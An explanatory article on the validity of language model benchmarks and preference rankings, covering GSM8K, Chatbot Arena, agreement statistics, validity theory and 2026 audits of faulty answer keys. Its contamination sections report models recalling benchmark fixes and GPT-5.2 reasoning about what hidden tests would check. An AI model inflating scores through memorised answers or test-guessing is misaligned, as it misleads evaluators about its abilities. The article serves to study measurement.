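# Validity of language model benchmarks and human preference scores

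## What benchmark and preference scores are, and what makes a score valid

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a request; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Developers, buyers and researchers compare language models mainly by two kinds of score. A benchmark score comes from giving a model a fixed set of questions or tasks (the items) and marking its responses by a rule. A preference score comes from people who read two responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A statistical model then turns thousands of these choices into a ranking.

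People use a model's score on a particular set of tasks to learn about a construct, the psychologists' word for an ability or quality that no one can observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning or helpfulness. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the construct. A score can be calculated correctly and come out the same every time but still have very little construct validity.

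### A benchmark: GSM8K

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, with a thousand for testing and the rest for training. Each problem takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school pupil should be able to solve them all. One training problem, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, says that Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and asks how many she sold altogether. The answer is 48 + 24 = 72.

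*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, distinguishes between the phenomenon, the task and the metric, which the phrase "the GSM8K score" conflates. In GSM8K, the phenomenon, which is the paper's word for the construct, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, which is whether the final answer equals the one in the answer key.

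Separating these parts is useful because one can change while the others stay the same. Someone could test the same construct with geometry proofs, or keep the question about Natalia's clips and grade every line of the working. Under exact match, a response with perfect reasoning until an error in the last addition gets no credit, while one based on a misreading of the question gets full credit if it happens to end in 72. Cobbe and colleagues labelled sample solutions by the final answer alone, and report that some of those labelled "correct" used flawed reasoning.

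Later results on GSM8K show why a high score needs interpreting. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced the benchmark, estimated from what it called a naive extrapolation that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to solve 80% of the test. That is more than fifty thousand times the size of the largest model the paper used. *TinyGSM* (2023) described how small models passed 80%. GPT-3.5 wrote a large set of problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions as short Python programs. Training on these raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a second model to pick the best of several candidate solutions raised the score above 80%. The small model may have learned to reason in several steps, or it may have learned this type of problem very well, and deciding which takes evidence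 from outside the test.

### A preference score: one vote

The best-known source of preference scores is Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models respond side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, or for "tie" or "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

In one of their examples, a visitor pasted in a multiple-choice quiz question with three options. It said that all plants have a haploid form, with one set of chromosomes, and a diploid form, with two, and asked for the name of the change from one to the other. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, replied only "an alternation of generations". Llama-2-13B-chat, a much smaller model from Meta, chose the same option and added one paragraph explaining the two forms and another explaining why the other options were wrong.

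Suppose the visitor votes for the longer response. Arena then records a win for Llama over GPT-4-Turbo and reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking. A Bradley–Terry model converts the wins and losses from these votes into one strength value for each language model.

Both responses were correct, so correctness cannot have decided this vote. A pupil checking a quiz might want the bare phrase, and a pupil revising for an exam might want the explanation. Arena instructs visitors in *How It Works* to decide "which answer best fits your needs", so the vote depends on the visitor's purpose but doesn't record it. Chiang and colleagues chose this design because they thought it too hard to hold a large crowd to one rubric, a list of written criteria that a marker applies one by one ("names the right option", "explains the term", "contains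 no false statement"). Comparing two responses is easier for visitors, but it combines every criterion they care about into a single vote.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements give the same result. Its most familiar form is test–retest reliability, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes as the stability of scores over time. Validity concerns what the result is evidence of.

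Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, give the example of LinkedIn, which ranks players of its puzzle games by completion speed and tells them that they are smarter than 95% of CEOs. Suppose a practised player finishes the sudoku in three minutes on Monday, Tuesday and Friday. This measurement is highly repeatable and may be an excellent measure of sudoku speed, but it is a poor measure of intelligence, and adding a hundred more puzzles would not improve it.

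Measurement error can be random or systematic. Random error sometimes raises a score and sometimes lowers it, so it shrinks as the tester adds items or repeats the test. Systematic error shifts the score in the same direction every time, so repeating the test makes the score more precise without correcting it.

Reliability still matters for validity, because noise hides real relationships. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on psychological research with language models, draws on the standard result that measurement error in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them. In symbols,

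$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{rel}_X \times \text{rel}_Y}$$

where rel<sub>X</sub> and rel<sub>Y</sub> are the reliabilities of the two measures, each between 0 and 1. Take a benchmark with reliability 0.7 and a measure of real-world performance with reliability 0.8. Even if the two underlying qualities moved in perfect step, the observed correlation would reach only √0.56, or about 0.75. Established psychological tests for humans commonly have reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.90, and according to *From Prompts to Constructs* many measurements of language models fall well below that under realistic conditions. The paper mostly has personality-style questionnaires in mind, so the comparison need not carry over to a mathematics test.

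Papers do not always distinguish reliability from validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) rightly treats reliable benchmarks as only a means to estimating capabilities, but it counts contamination among the threats to reliability. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A model that has memorised the answers will score consistently high when retested, so contamination is better described as a threat to validity.

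### Four kinds of evidence

Nobody can look up the validity of a score. People argue for it from several sorts of evidence, and four come up constantly.

Content validity is how well a test's items cover the field they are meant to represent. GSM8K covers grade-school arithmetic well, since its makers worked to avoid problems built on the same template, but almost none of its problems go beyond early algebra. Its content validity is therefore good as a test of school word problems but poor as a test of mathematics as a whole.

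Criterion validity is how well a score predicts or matches an outcome outside the test. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, tested the criterion validity of MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They matched exam questions to hospital cases that depended on the same drug or diagnosis, and found that a correct exam answer only weakly predicted whether the model would get the matching cases right.

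Convergent evidence is a correlation between a score and other measures of the same construct. If GSM8K measures multi-step mathematical reasoning, the models that score highest on it should also score highest on another set of word problems written by different people.

The counterpart is discriminant evidence, which means that the score should correlate less with measures of different constructs. An experiment by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, illustrates this. They trained LLaMA-7B, a model with no previous training as a chat assistant, on about 3,000 conversations and then gave it two tests. MT-Bench has 80 open-ended conversational questions, and GPT-4 graded the responses out of ten. A language model used this way is called an LLM judge. MMLU is a large multiple-choice test of knowledge.

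| | MT-Bench (out of 10) | MMLU (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| After training on about 3,000 conversations | 5.95 | 37.3 |

The conversational score more than doubled while the knowledge score hardly moved, which suggests that MT-Bench and MMLU measure largely different things. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model had quickly learned a style that GPT-4 rates highly. That explanation supports treating the two scores as different, but it also leaves unclear whether MT-Bench measures helpfulness or style.

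Discriminant evidence is scarcer than convergent evidence and usually more informative. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) points out that strong models tend to do well on everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate unless the analyst controls for general strength. Two reasoning tests should therefore correlate more strongly with each other than with, say, a translation test before their correlation counts as good evidence that both measure reasoning.

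### Agreement between annotators

Where people supply the judgements, the usual check on quality is inter-annotator agreement: how often two annotators give the same label to the same item. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who choose at random between left and right will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

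Suppose two annotators agree on 80% of comparisons, where chance alone would give 50%. Their agreement exceeds chance by 30 percentage points out of a possible 50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Real figures are close to this example. On the first round of MT-Bench questions, Zheng and colleagues found that pairs of human labellers agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded, against a chance level of 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.62. With ties included, they agreed 63% of the time against a chance level of 33%, a kappa of roughly 0.45. The labellers and questions were the same, and agreement was lower because "no difference" counted as a verdict.

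The expected agreement in a kappa can be estimated in more than one way, so it is worth checking which method a reported kappa uses. The Brennan–Prediger version assumes that every label is equally likely. Bean and colleagues used it on their own review and got an average of 0.524 between two readers of the same papers, so even experts filling in a form about validity agree only moderately. Cohen's version estimates expected agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. The choice can matter a lot. If two annotators each independently pick the longer response 90% of the time, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items by chance, and an observed agreement of 80% then gives a Cohen's kappa slightly below zero.

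Annotators can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, but not for agreement that comes from a shared mistake. For example, two annotators who both trust a confident tone, or who both skip checking a date, can make the same wrong judgment.

Chiang and colleagues found a version of this problem when they asked experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley, to rejudge a sample of Arena contests. The experts spent three to five minutes on each contest and checked facts with a search engine. Depending on which models were competing, two experts agreed with each other 79.4% or 89.8% of the time, while the crowd agreed with an expert between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The experts' fact-checking exposed those errors, which agreement within the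 crowd could not have done. Disagreement does not prove error either, because the experts differed mostly on requests with no single right answer, like the one about plants.

The same caution applies to answer keys and LLM judges. GSM8K's contractors re-solved one another's problems, and its makers repaired or discarded any problem on which the answers differed. A second check on a smaller set still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems, which Cobbe and colleagues treat as their estimate of the share with serious faults. They add that subtle errors may be more common. This caveat is warranted because two solvers who misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way will confirm a wrong answer. For LLM judges, Zheng and colleagues found that adding sample verdicts to GPT-4's instructions made its choice more consistent when the order of the two responses was swapped. It made the same choice 77.5%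 of the time, up from 65%, but they warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

### From construct to claim

Developers also use preference judgements to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's choices between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a response. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. Systematic errors in the original judgements can therefore affect the language model's behaviour as well as its ranking.

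Both kinds of score rest on the same chain of steps. Alaa and colleagues borrow theirs from psychological testing, where a test subject and a construct lead to an instrument, a score and finally an inference. With the marking set out as a step of its own, the chain looks like this for the two examples:

| Step | GSM8K | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Multi-step mathematical reasoning | Helpfulness to the person asking |
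| Items | Word problems by paid contractors | Whatever visitors choose to type |
| Marking | Exact match with an answer key | The visitor's own choice |
| Score | Percentage correct on the test problems | A strength value from wins and losses |
| Claim | "This model can reason mathematically" | "People find this model more helpful" |

Each step needs its own defence, and a strong one does not make up for a weak one. A flawless answer key does not help if the questions cover the wrong field, nor do thousands of votes if the voters cannot tell true statements from false ones. For GSM8K, most of the steps are reasonably well supported. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics, though contamination has probably inflated the scores over time. Their main reservation about its interpretation concerns the last row, where readers infer from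 "solves school word problems" that a model "reasons logically", without evidence for that inference.

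## From an ability to a set of questions

To score a model on "reasoning", benchmark designers have to decide what the word covers, which tasks require it, and which examples of those tasks to put in the test. Each decision leaves something out, and readers can't tell what from the final percentage.

Psychologists have a fairly settled framework for defining reasoning in people, Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts mental abilities into three layers. Narrow tasks are at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory are in the middle, and a general factor is at the top. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) lists some reasoning tasks: continuing a sequence such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13; working through a syllogism; and planning a multi-step search. GSM8K's school word problems require a little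 planning but hardly test the other skills. Psychologists use the term construct underrepresentation when a test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure.

Scores can also vary for reasons other than the ability being measured. The GSM8K paper attributes the difficulty of its problems to reading comprehension as well as logical reasoning, and every problem also requires correct arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest rating each problem by how much reading and logic it requires. They also suggest letting a model answer with an expression, such as 48 + 48/2, and having the scoring program calculate the result, so that an arithmetic mistake doesn't count as a failure to reason.

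Benchmark makers then have to choose the items. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, say that a tester ordinarily establishes content validity by defining a universe of items and sampling systematically within it. Benchmark makers can seldom list every possible item, so they often use whatever items are available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score is little evidence that a language model can solve problems with larger numbers, on which such models struggle. Adding more AIME problems would not help, because the setters chose all of them in the same way.

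### Three accounts of what validity requires

Suppose a model scores 95% on GSM8K. Psychologists disagree about what would have to be true for this score to be a valid measure of reasoning.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote for cases in which neither an outside criterion nor a list of contents fully defines the quality being measured. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. These laws, which may be statistical, connect constructs with one another and with things people can observe. Together they form a nomological network (from *nomos*, Greek for "law"). A tester uses the network to predict how scores should behave, then checks whether they do.

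Their example is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam, but that could equally mean the test measures academic ambition. The other correlations fit anxiety but not ambition: the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims.

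Under the network account, validating GSM8K means checking whether models that score well on it also do well on syllogisms and planning, and better than their general strength would predict. Cronbach and Meehl relay a similar rule about coaching, which says that a test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, and a poor one if coaching raises only the score. The small models that scored above 80% after training on imitation GSM8K problems were coached in this sense, so applying the rule to them means checking whether their other reasoning improved too.

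Cronbach and Meehl wanted an estimate of how much of the variation in scores the construct accounts for, rather than a verdict of "valid" or "invalid", and they showed how to put bounds on it. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound on creativity's share. That share then lies between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range but more informative than a verdict of "valid".

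Samuel Messick shifted the question of validity from the test to what people do with its scores. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, treats construct validity as the only kind of validity, covering the interpretation and use of a score, the evidence for them, and their consequences. Michael Kane later refined this view by requiring testers to make an explicit argument, in which they state and support the assumptions that link a score to a conclusion.

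A school that relies on the 95% score to justify using a model to check arithmetic homework has to assume that exact match marks answers correctly, that the test problems resemble the school's problems, and that a model which can solve a problem can also spot a pupil's mistake in it. GSM8K provides no evidence for the last assumption. An argument that the model "can reason" needs different assumptions and much more support. On this account, the same score can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another, and its validity also depends on the consequences of using it, such as whether teachers stop reading their pupils' working.

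Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think that validity is simpler than all this suggests. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. GSM8K is then a valid test of multi-step reasoning if language models have such an ability and differences in it cause the differences in their scores. If the differences come from memorised answers, the test has failed to measure reasoning, however well its scores correlate with those of other tests. In his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom objects that nearly everything correlates with everything else to some extent, so if correlation were enough for validity, every test would be a valid measure of almost anything.

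### The case for the network

Freiesleben argues that researchers who study the capabilities of language models should follow Cronbach and Meehl. He objects to the causal account because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. A defender could point to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular parts of its internals. Freiesleben replies that this work has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris or adding numbers, and nothing comparable for reasoning. A stricter defender could say that people should then stop talking about model capabilities altogether, but Freiesleben thinks this goes too far, because such talk helps people describe and predict what models do.

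He objects that Messick and Kane, by including ethics and consequences in validity, make it so broad that nobody can say where a tester establishes it. He adds that their account is little help in working out what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need the support of a nomological network.

In Freiesleben's procedure, researchers draw up the network before they write any items. They then build and validate a benchmark for each narrow task, and combine the task scores into a weighted average that serves as the reasoning score. Finally, they check the scores of many models against the network. If they start from the human theory, reasoning should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

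The last prediction is a weak point because strong models tend to do well on everything, so reasoning scores would probably correlate with emotional intelligence scores however good the items were. Freiesleben recognises that a prediction can fail because of either the benchmark or the theory, and he would often suspect the benchmark first, which is sensible while benchmarks are so poor. But here that could lead researchers to repair sound items when the problem is that models differ from people. They could revise the network instead, but by his own account that would change the meaning of "reasoning". Readers would still take the word in its everyday sense, and he started from a human theory partly to keep the two senses together.

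Psychology's record with nomological networks isn't encouraging either. Borsboom calls the field's networks "nomological sketchwork", too vague to pin down what a concept means. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with such networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben answers that it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas researchers can easily run a model on many benchmarks. This addresses the shortage of data but not the vagueness of the laws that make up the networks.

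The causal account also seems to claim less when it is read as advice about what to study. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to examine the processes by which an attribute affects scores. A researcher can do some of this for GSM8K without deciding whether reasoning exists, by changing the names and numbers in a problem, or adding an irrelevant sentence, and checking whether the model still answers correctly. Cronbach and Meehl give similar advice, noting that a low score on a mathematics test means something different if students' errors often come from misreading the question.

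So the accounts differ more in philosophy than in the work they require. Freiesleben's advice is the best of the three for someone about to build a reasoning benchmark, because it requires a definition early, when changing it is still easy. Messick and Kane ask a more useful question for the school choosing a homework checker.

### What benchmark makers do

Bean and colleagues examined how far benchmark makers meet standards like these. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to cut the list to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of those and filled in a questionnaire on each.

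Two reviewers independently read a random 46 of the papers, which makes it possible to set the main findings beside the reviewers' agreement on the same question:

| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Makers define the phenomenon | 78.2% | 0.073 |
| Definition is contested (share of those defined) | 47.8% | 0.317 |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 0.146 |
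| Samples at least some items at random | 17.1% | 0.122 |
| Uses exact match, at least in part | 81.3% | 0.512 |
| Makers offer evidence of validity | 53.4% | 0.305 |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not reported |

The review's overall kappa of 0.524 is an average over 30 questions. Easily checked facts, such as whether the benchmark is publicly available (0.939), raise the average, while several of the most quoted findings rest on much weaker agreement. Two reviewers gave the same answer 54% of the time on whether a paper defines its phenomenon. If each had said yes to 78% of papers at random, they would have agreed on about 66%. The 78.2% figure for papers that define their phenomenon is therefore very rough. The 47.8% figure for contested definitions is also rough, because the tallies in the appendix give 225 contested definitions and 203 widely agreed ones,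 which puts the contested share slightly above half. The data support only "about half" for that share.

The selection also has limits. The keyword search could miss a benchmark whose abstract called it a "dataset" or a "test suite". The pool excluded benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those that appeared in medical or legal journals. Bean and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini's screening against human judgement on 50 papers, of which only nine belonged in the review. The model kept eight of them, so its reported recall of 89% is based on only nine papers. The review also gives every benchmark equal weight, regardless of how many developers use it.

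None of this shows that the benchmarks are valid, because reviewers who can't agree on whether a paper contains a definition have probably not been reading clear definitions. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the other that it does not. Reasoning was the most common phenomenon in the review, at 18.5% of benchmarks.

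### Eight recommendations and their support

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings. They developed it by reading the reviewers' annotations and refining the results over five meetings, so the review shows how common each practice is but not whether it improves measurement. Support for that claim has to come from the arguments and earlier studies the review cites.

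| Recommendation | What it asks of benchmark makers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State its scope and its parts | Argument |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Separate out skills such as following a strict output format | Studies in which format rules affected performance |
| Build a representative dataset | Sample from a defined space of tasks | Argument, and work on testing with fewer items |
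| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Compare results on the old and new versions | Argument |
| Prepare for contamination | Hold some items back and test for leaks | Lower scores on new questions similar to GSM8K's |
| Use statistical methods | Report sample size and uncertainty | Statistical theory |
| Analyse errors | Find out whether failures reflect the phenomenon | Cases in which GSM8K error types guided improvements to models |
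| Justify validity | Defend each step from definition to claim | Argument |

The precaution against contamination has the most direct support. When researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, models scored markedly lower on them, so the precaution changes the estimate of what a model can do. The evidence on output formats shows that the problem is real, but not that the suggested fixes solve it. Work on smaller tests is weaker evidence still, because a short test can reproduce a long test's score and inherit all its faults. Error analysis has helped people build better models, but that doesn't show that it helps measure them better.

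To test a recommended practice directly, researchers could build two versions of a benchmark, one with the practice and one without, and see which better predicts performance elsewhere. Bean and colleagues report no such test for any of their eight recommendations. Some hardly need one; for example, a one-point lead clearly means little without an estimate of its uncertainty. It is much less obvious that a written definition leads to better items, and researchers could test this.

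### Inspecting what the items cover

A buyer who wants to know whether a benchmark covers a particular use has usually had to rely on its description or read the items. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search tool for this. The user describes a use in plain words, such as "write a function in Go". A language model writes a few sample questions for that use, the tool finds the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites, and an LLM judge then removes those that are plainly off topic.

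To look for gaps in coverage, Diddee and colleagues took 20 broad skills and varied one detail of each. For writing functions they varied the programming language and recorded what share of the retrieved items the judge called relevant:

| Language | Share relevant |
|---|---|
| Python | 0.867 |
| C++ | 0.741 |
| Rust | 0.478 |
| JavaScript | 0.346 |
| Java | 0.286 |
| Go | 0.100 |

A team that writes Go would learn little from a "coding" score built on items like these. Creative writing was more even, with 0.759 for fantasy and 0.517 for historical fiction. A simple keyword search showed the same trends, so the gaps do not seem to come from the tool's search method.

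The exact shares are less reliable than the pattern. They describe the items the tool returned, not the whole collection, and an LLM judged which items were relevant. In a separate check, ten practitioners rated retrieved items for 71 uses, with three people rating each item. Agreement between them was low, with kappas from 0.10 to 0.29, though they mostly disagreed over "relevant" and "partially relevant". On uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, the LLM gave much higher ratings than the practitioners did, with a mean of 0.88 compared with 0.58. BenchBrowser is best used to find items that a person then reads.

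Tests with the same label can contain very different questions. For "solving puzzles", the dedicated benchmark includes a question about how many non-gold objects lie to the right of a pencil in a row on a desk, while another suite includes a beginner's request for help with a crossword. On questions about Hinduism, models that ranked at the top on a multiple-choice test fell nearly to the bottom on items that required them to complete a passage. The two sets of questions differed in content, format and marking.

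### Benchmarks that stand for everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that "general intelligence" and "language understanding", which are even harder to cover than "coding", cannot be captured by a benchmark. The paper appeared before most of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review existed. Its title comes from a *Sesame Street* picture book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything. The rooms hold only what somebody chose to put in them, and the door marked "everything else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues compare this museum to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, which researchers treated as measures of general progress. Every dataset is finite, and particular people gathered it from particular places, so Raji and colleagues conclude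 that no dataset, however large, can represent general ability.

This seems right as a point about content validity, because sampling needs a universe to sample from and nobody can write one down for general ability. But it doesn't rule out every general claim, since a narrow test can predict something broad. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer may use a block test without caring whether workers can manipulate blocks, because the score predicts something that matters. A benchmark maker could defend a general claim in the same way, with evidence from outside the test.

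Bean and colleagues class 321 of the benchmarks they reviewed as tests of a general capability, but few benchmark makers have compared their results with results from more realistic settings. The review reports that 31.2% of benchmarks include such a comparison. According to its appendix, that figure combines 119 benchmarks that reviewers judged realistic in themselves with only 23 whose makers had made the comparison.

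## Faulty answer keys, leaked questions and test conditions

A model's score on a benchmark depends on more than the model's ability, even when the items cover their field well. The answer key may be wrong, or the items may have been in the model's training data. Some items contain shortcuts, which are clues that give away the expected answer. Shortcuts are a known problem in medical exam questions. The wording of the request, the software around the model and the scoring rule also affect the score.

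### Sampling error and a faulty key

If the key to a 500-item test rejects the correct answer on 30 items (6%), a solver who answers every item correctly scores 94%. That error rate is realistic, since researchers who re-annotated part of MMLU in 2024 estimated that about 6% of its questions contained an error.

Suppose a developer reports a score of 97%, or 485 of the 500 items. The model must have given the key's wrong answer on at least 15 of the faulty items. It may have made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, picked up on a shortcut, or memorised the key. None of these is a reason to rate it above a solver who scored 94%.

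The score also has sampling error, because the 500 items are only some of those the makers could have written. If they drew the items at random, the usual 95% margin for a model that answers a share *p* of *n* items correctly is

$$\pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 90% correct on 500 items, the margin of sampling error is ±2.6 points. Reducing it to ±1 point would take about 3,500 items. Sampling error can't explain the 97% score, because the 94% ceiling applies to this particular set of items. It would matter if the 6% fault rate were estimated from a sample. An auditor who finds six faulty items in a random check of 100 can only conclude that somewhere between 3% and 12% of the full test is faulty. If 3% is faulty, a perfect solver could score 97%.

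Whether chance could explain the gap between two models' scores depends on which items each model solved. On a 500-item test, scores of 90% and 92% differ by ten items. If the higher-scoring model solved everything the other did and ten more, chance is an unlikely explanation. If it solved 35 items that the other missed, and missed 25 that the other solved, the gap could easily be chance. Close scores are common among the strongest models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which separate the strongest models poorly.

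### Audits of answer keys

In 2026, auditors found far more than 6% of problems faulty in three prominent benchmarks. The percentages are not directly comparable because they chose the problems in different ways.

| | FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Epoch AI, its maker | OpenAI, which curated it | OpenAI |
| Problems chosen | The whole set | 138 of 500, which OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently | 286 of 731, which an automated filter flagged |
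| Reviewers | AI-assisted review, then people | At least six engineers per problem | AI agents with a researcher; separately, five engineers per task |
| Share faulty | 42% of the set | 59.4% of the 138 | About 30% of the 731 |

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch released a new version in June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the set. This figure is credible because Epoch has little motive to exaggerate the errors in its own benchmark. If every error had made the correct answer unobtainable, a perfect solver could have scored only 58% on the old version. Anthropic's Claude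 Fable 5 scored 87% on the main part of the new version.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software. Each problem gives the model a bug report and the code of an open-source Python project, and the answer key is hidden tests from the project's own fix. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts check each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained.

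The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that enforced a detail missing from the bug report. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution fails if it gives the function any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work beyond what was in the bug report. One bug report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

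The 59.4% is a share of the problems that o3 often failed, where unfair tests would be expected. These faulty problems number 82, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the bug report alone, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%. The true share of faulty problems could be higher than 16.4%, because a sample of problems that a model fails will miss most of those whose tests accept bad solutions.

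OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing that benchmark too. An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken. Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 249 broken. Their count is a useful check because they formed their own view of each task before looking at the filter's analysis. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so both counts leave out any faults it missed.

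This audit did look for tests that were too weak. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Weak tests raise scores, and even a patch that passes good tests may fail a maintainer's review. Excluding the tasks with weak tests, both groups still found faults that might make a correct solution fail in roughly a quarter of the benchmark, which suggests a maximum score of about 76%. The best models had reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks, perhaps by guessing an unstated requirement or recalling the original fix. The engineers and agents may also have counted some tasks as broken that were unfair but possible to solve.

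OpenAI has an interest in these results, since tests that reject correct solutions lower its models' scores. It also published evidence that its models had been exposed to some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter appeared around version 4.1 of the software, and a guess that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

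### Leaked questions

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns each, to find out how common such recall was. All three reproduced details of some problems or their fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. This is good evidence that the models had seen the material, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores.

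One way to measure the gain is to write a new test that matches the old one and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write similar problems without help from a language model, and a second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. After further checks, they kept 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's. The resulting test, GSM1k, stayed private.

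The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. When Zhang and colleagues showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 of the new ones. Two models from before GSM8K's release also each scored about the same on both tests.

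Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, with drops across most sizes of the Phi and Mistral families. Sampling error on two tests of this size is about three points, so it can't explain the largest drops. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation. But even the models with large drops solved many of the new problems. Phi-2 dropped 6 points and still solved more than half of them.

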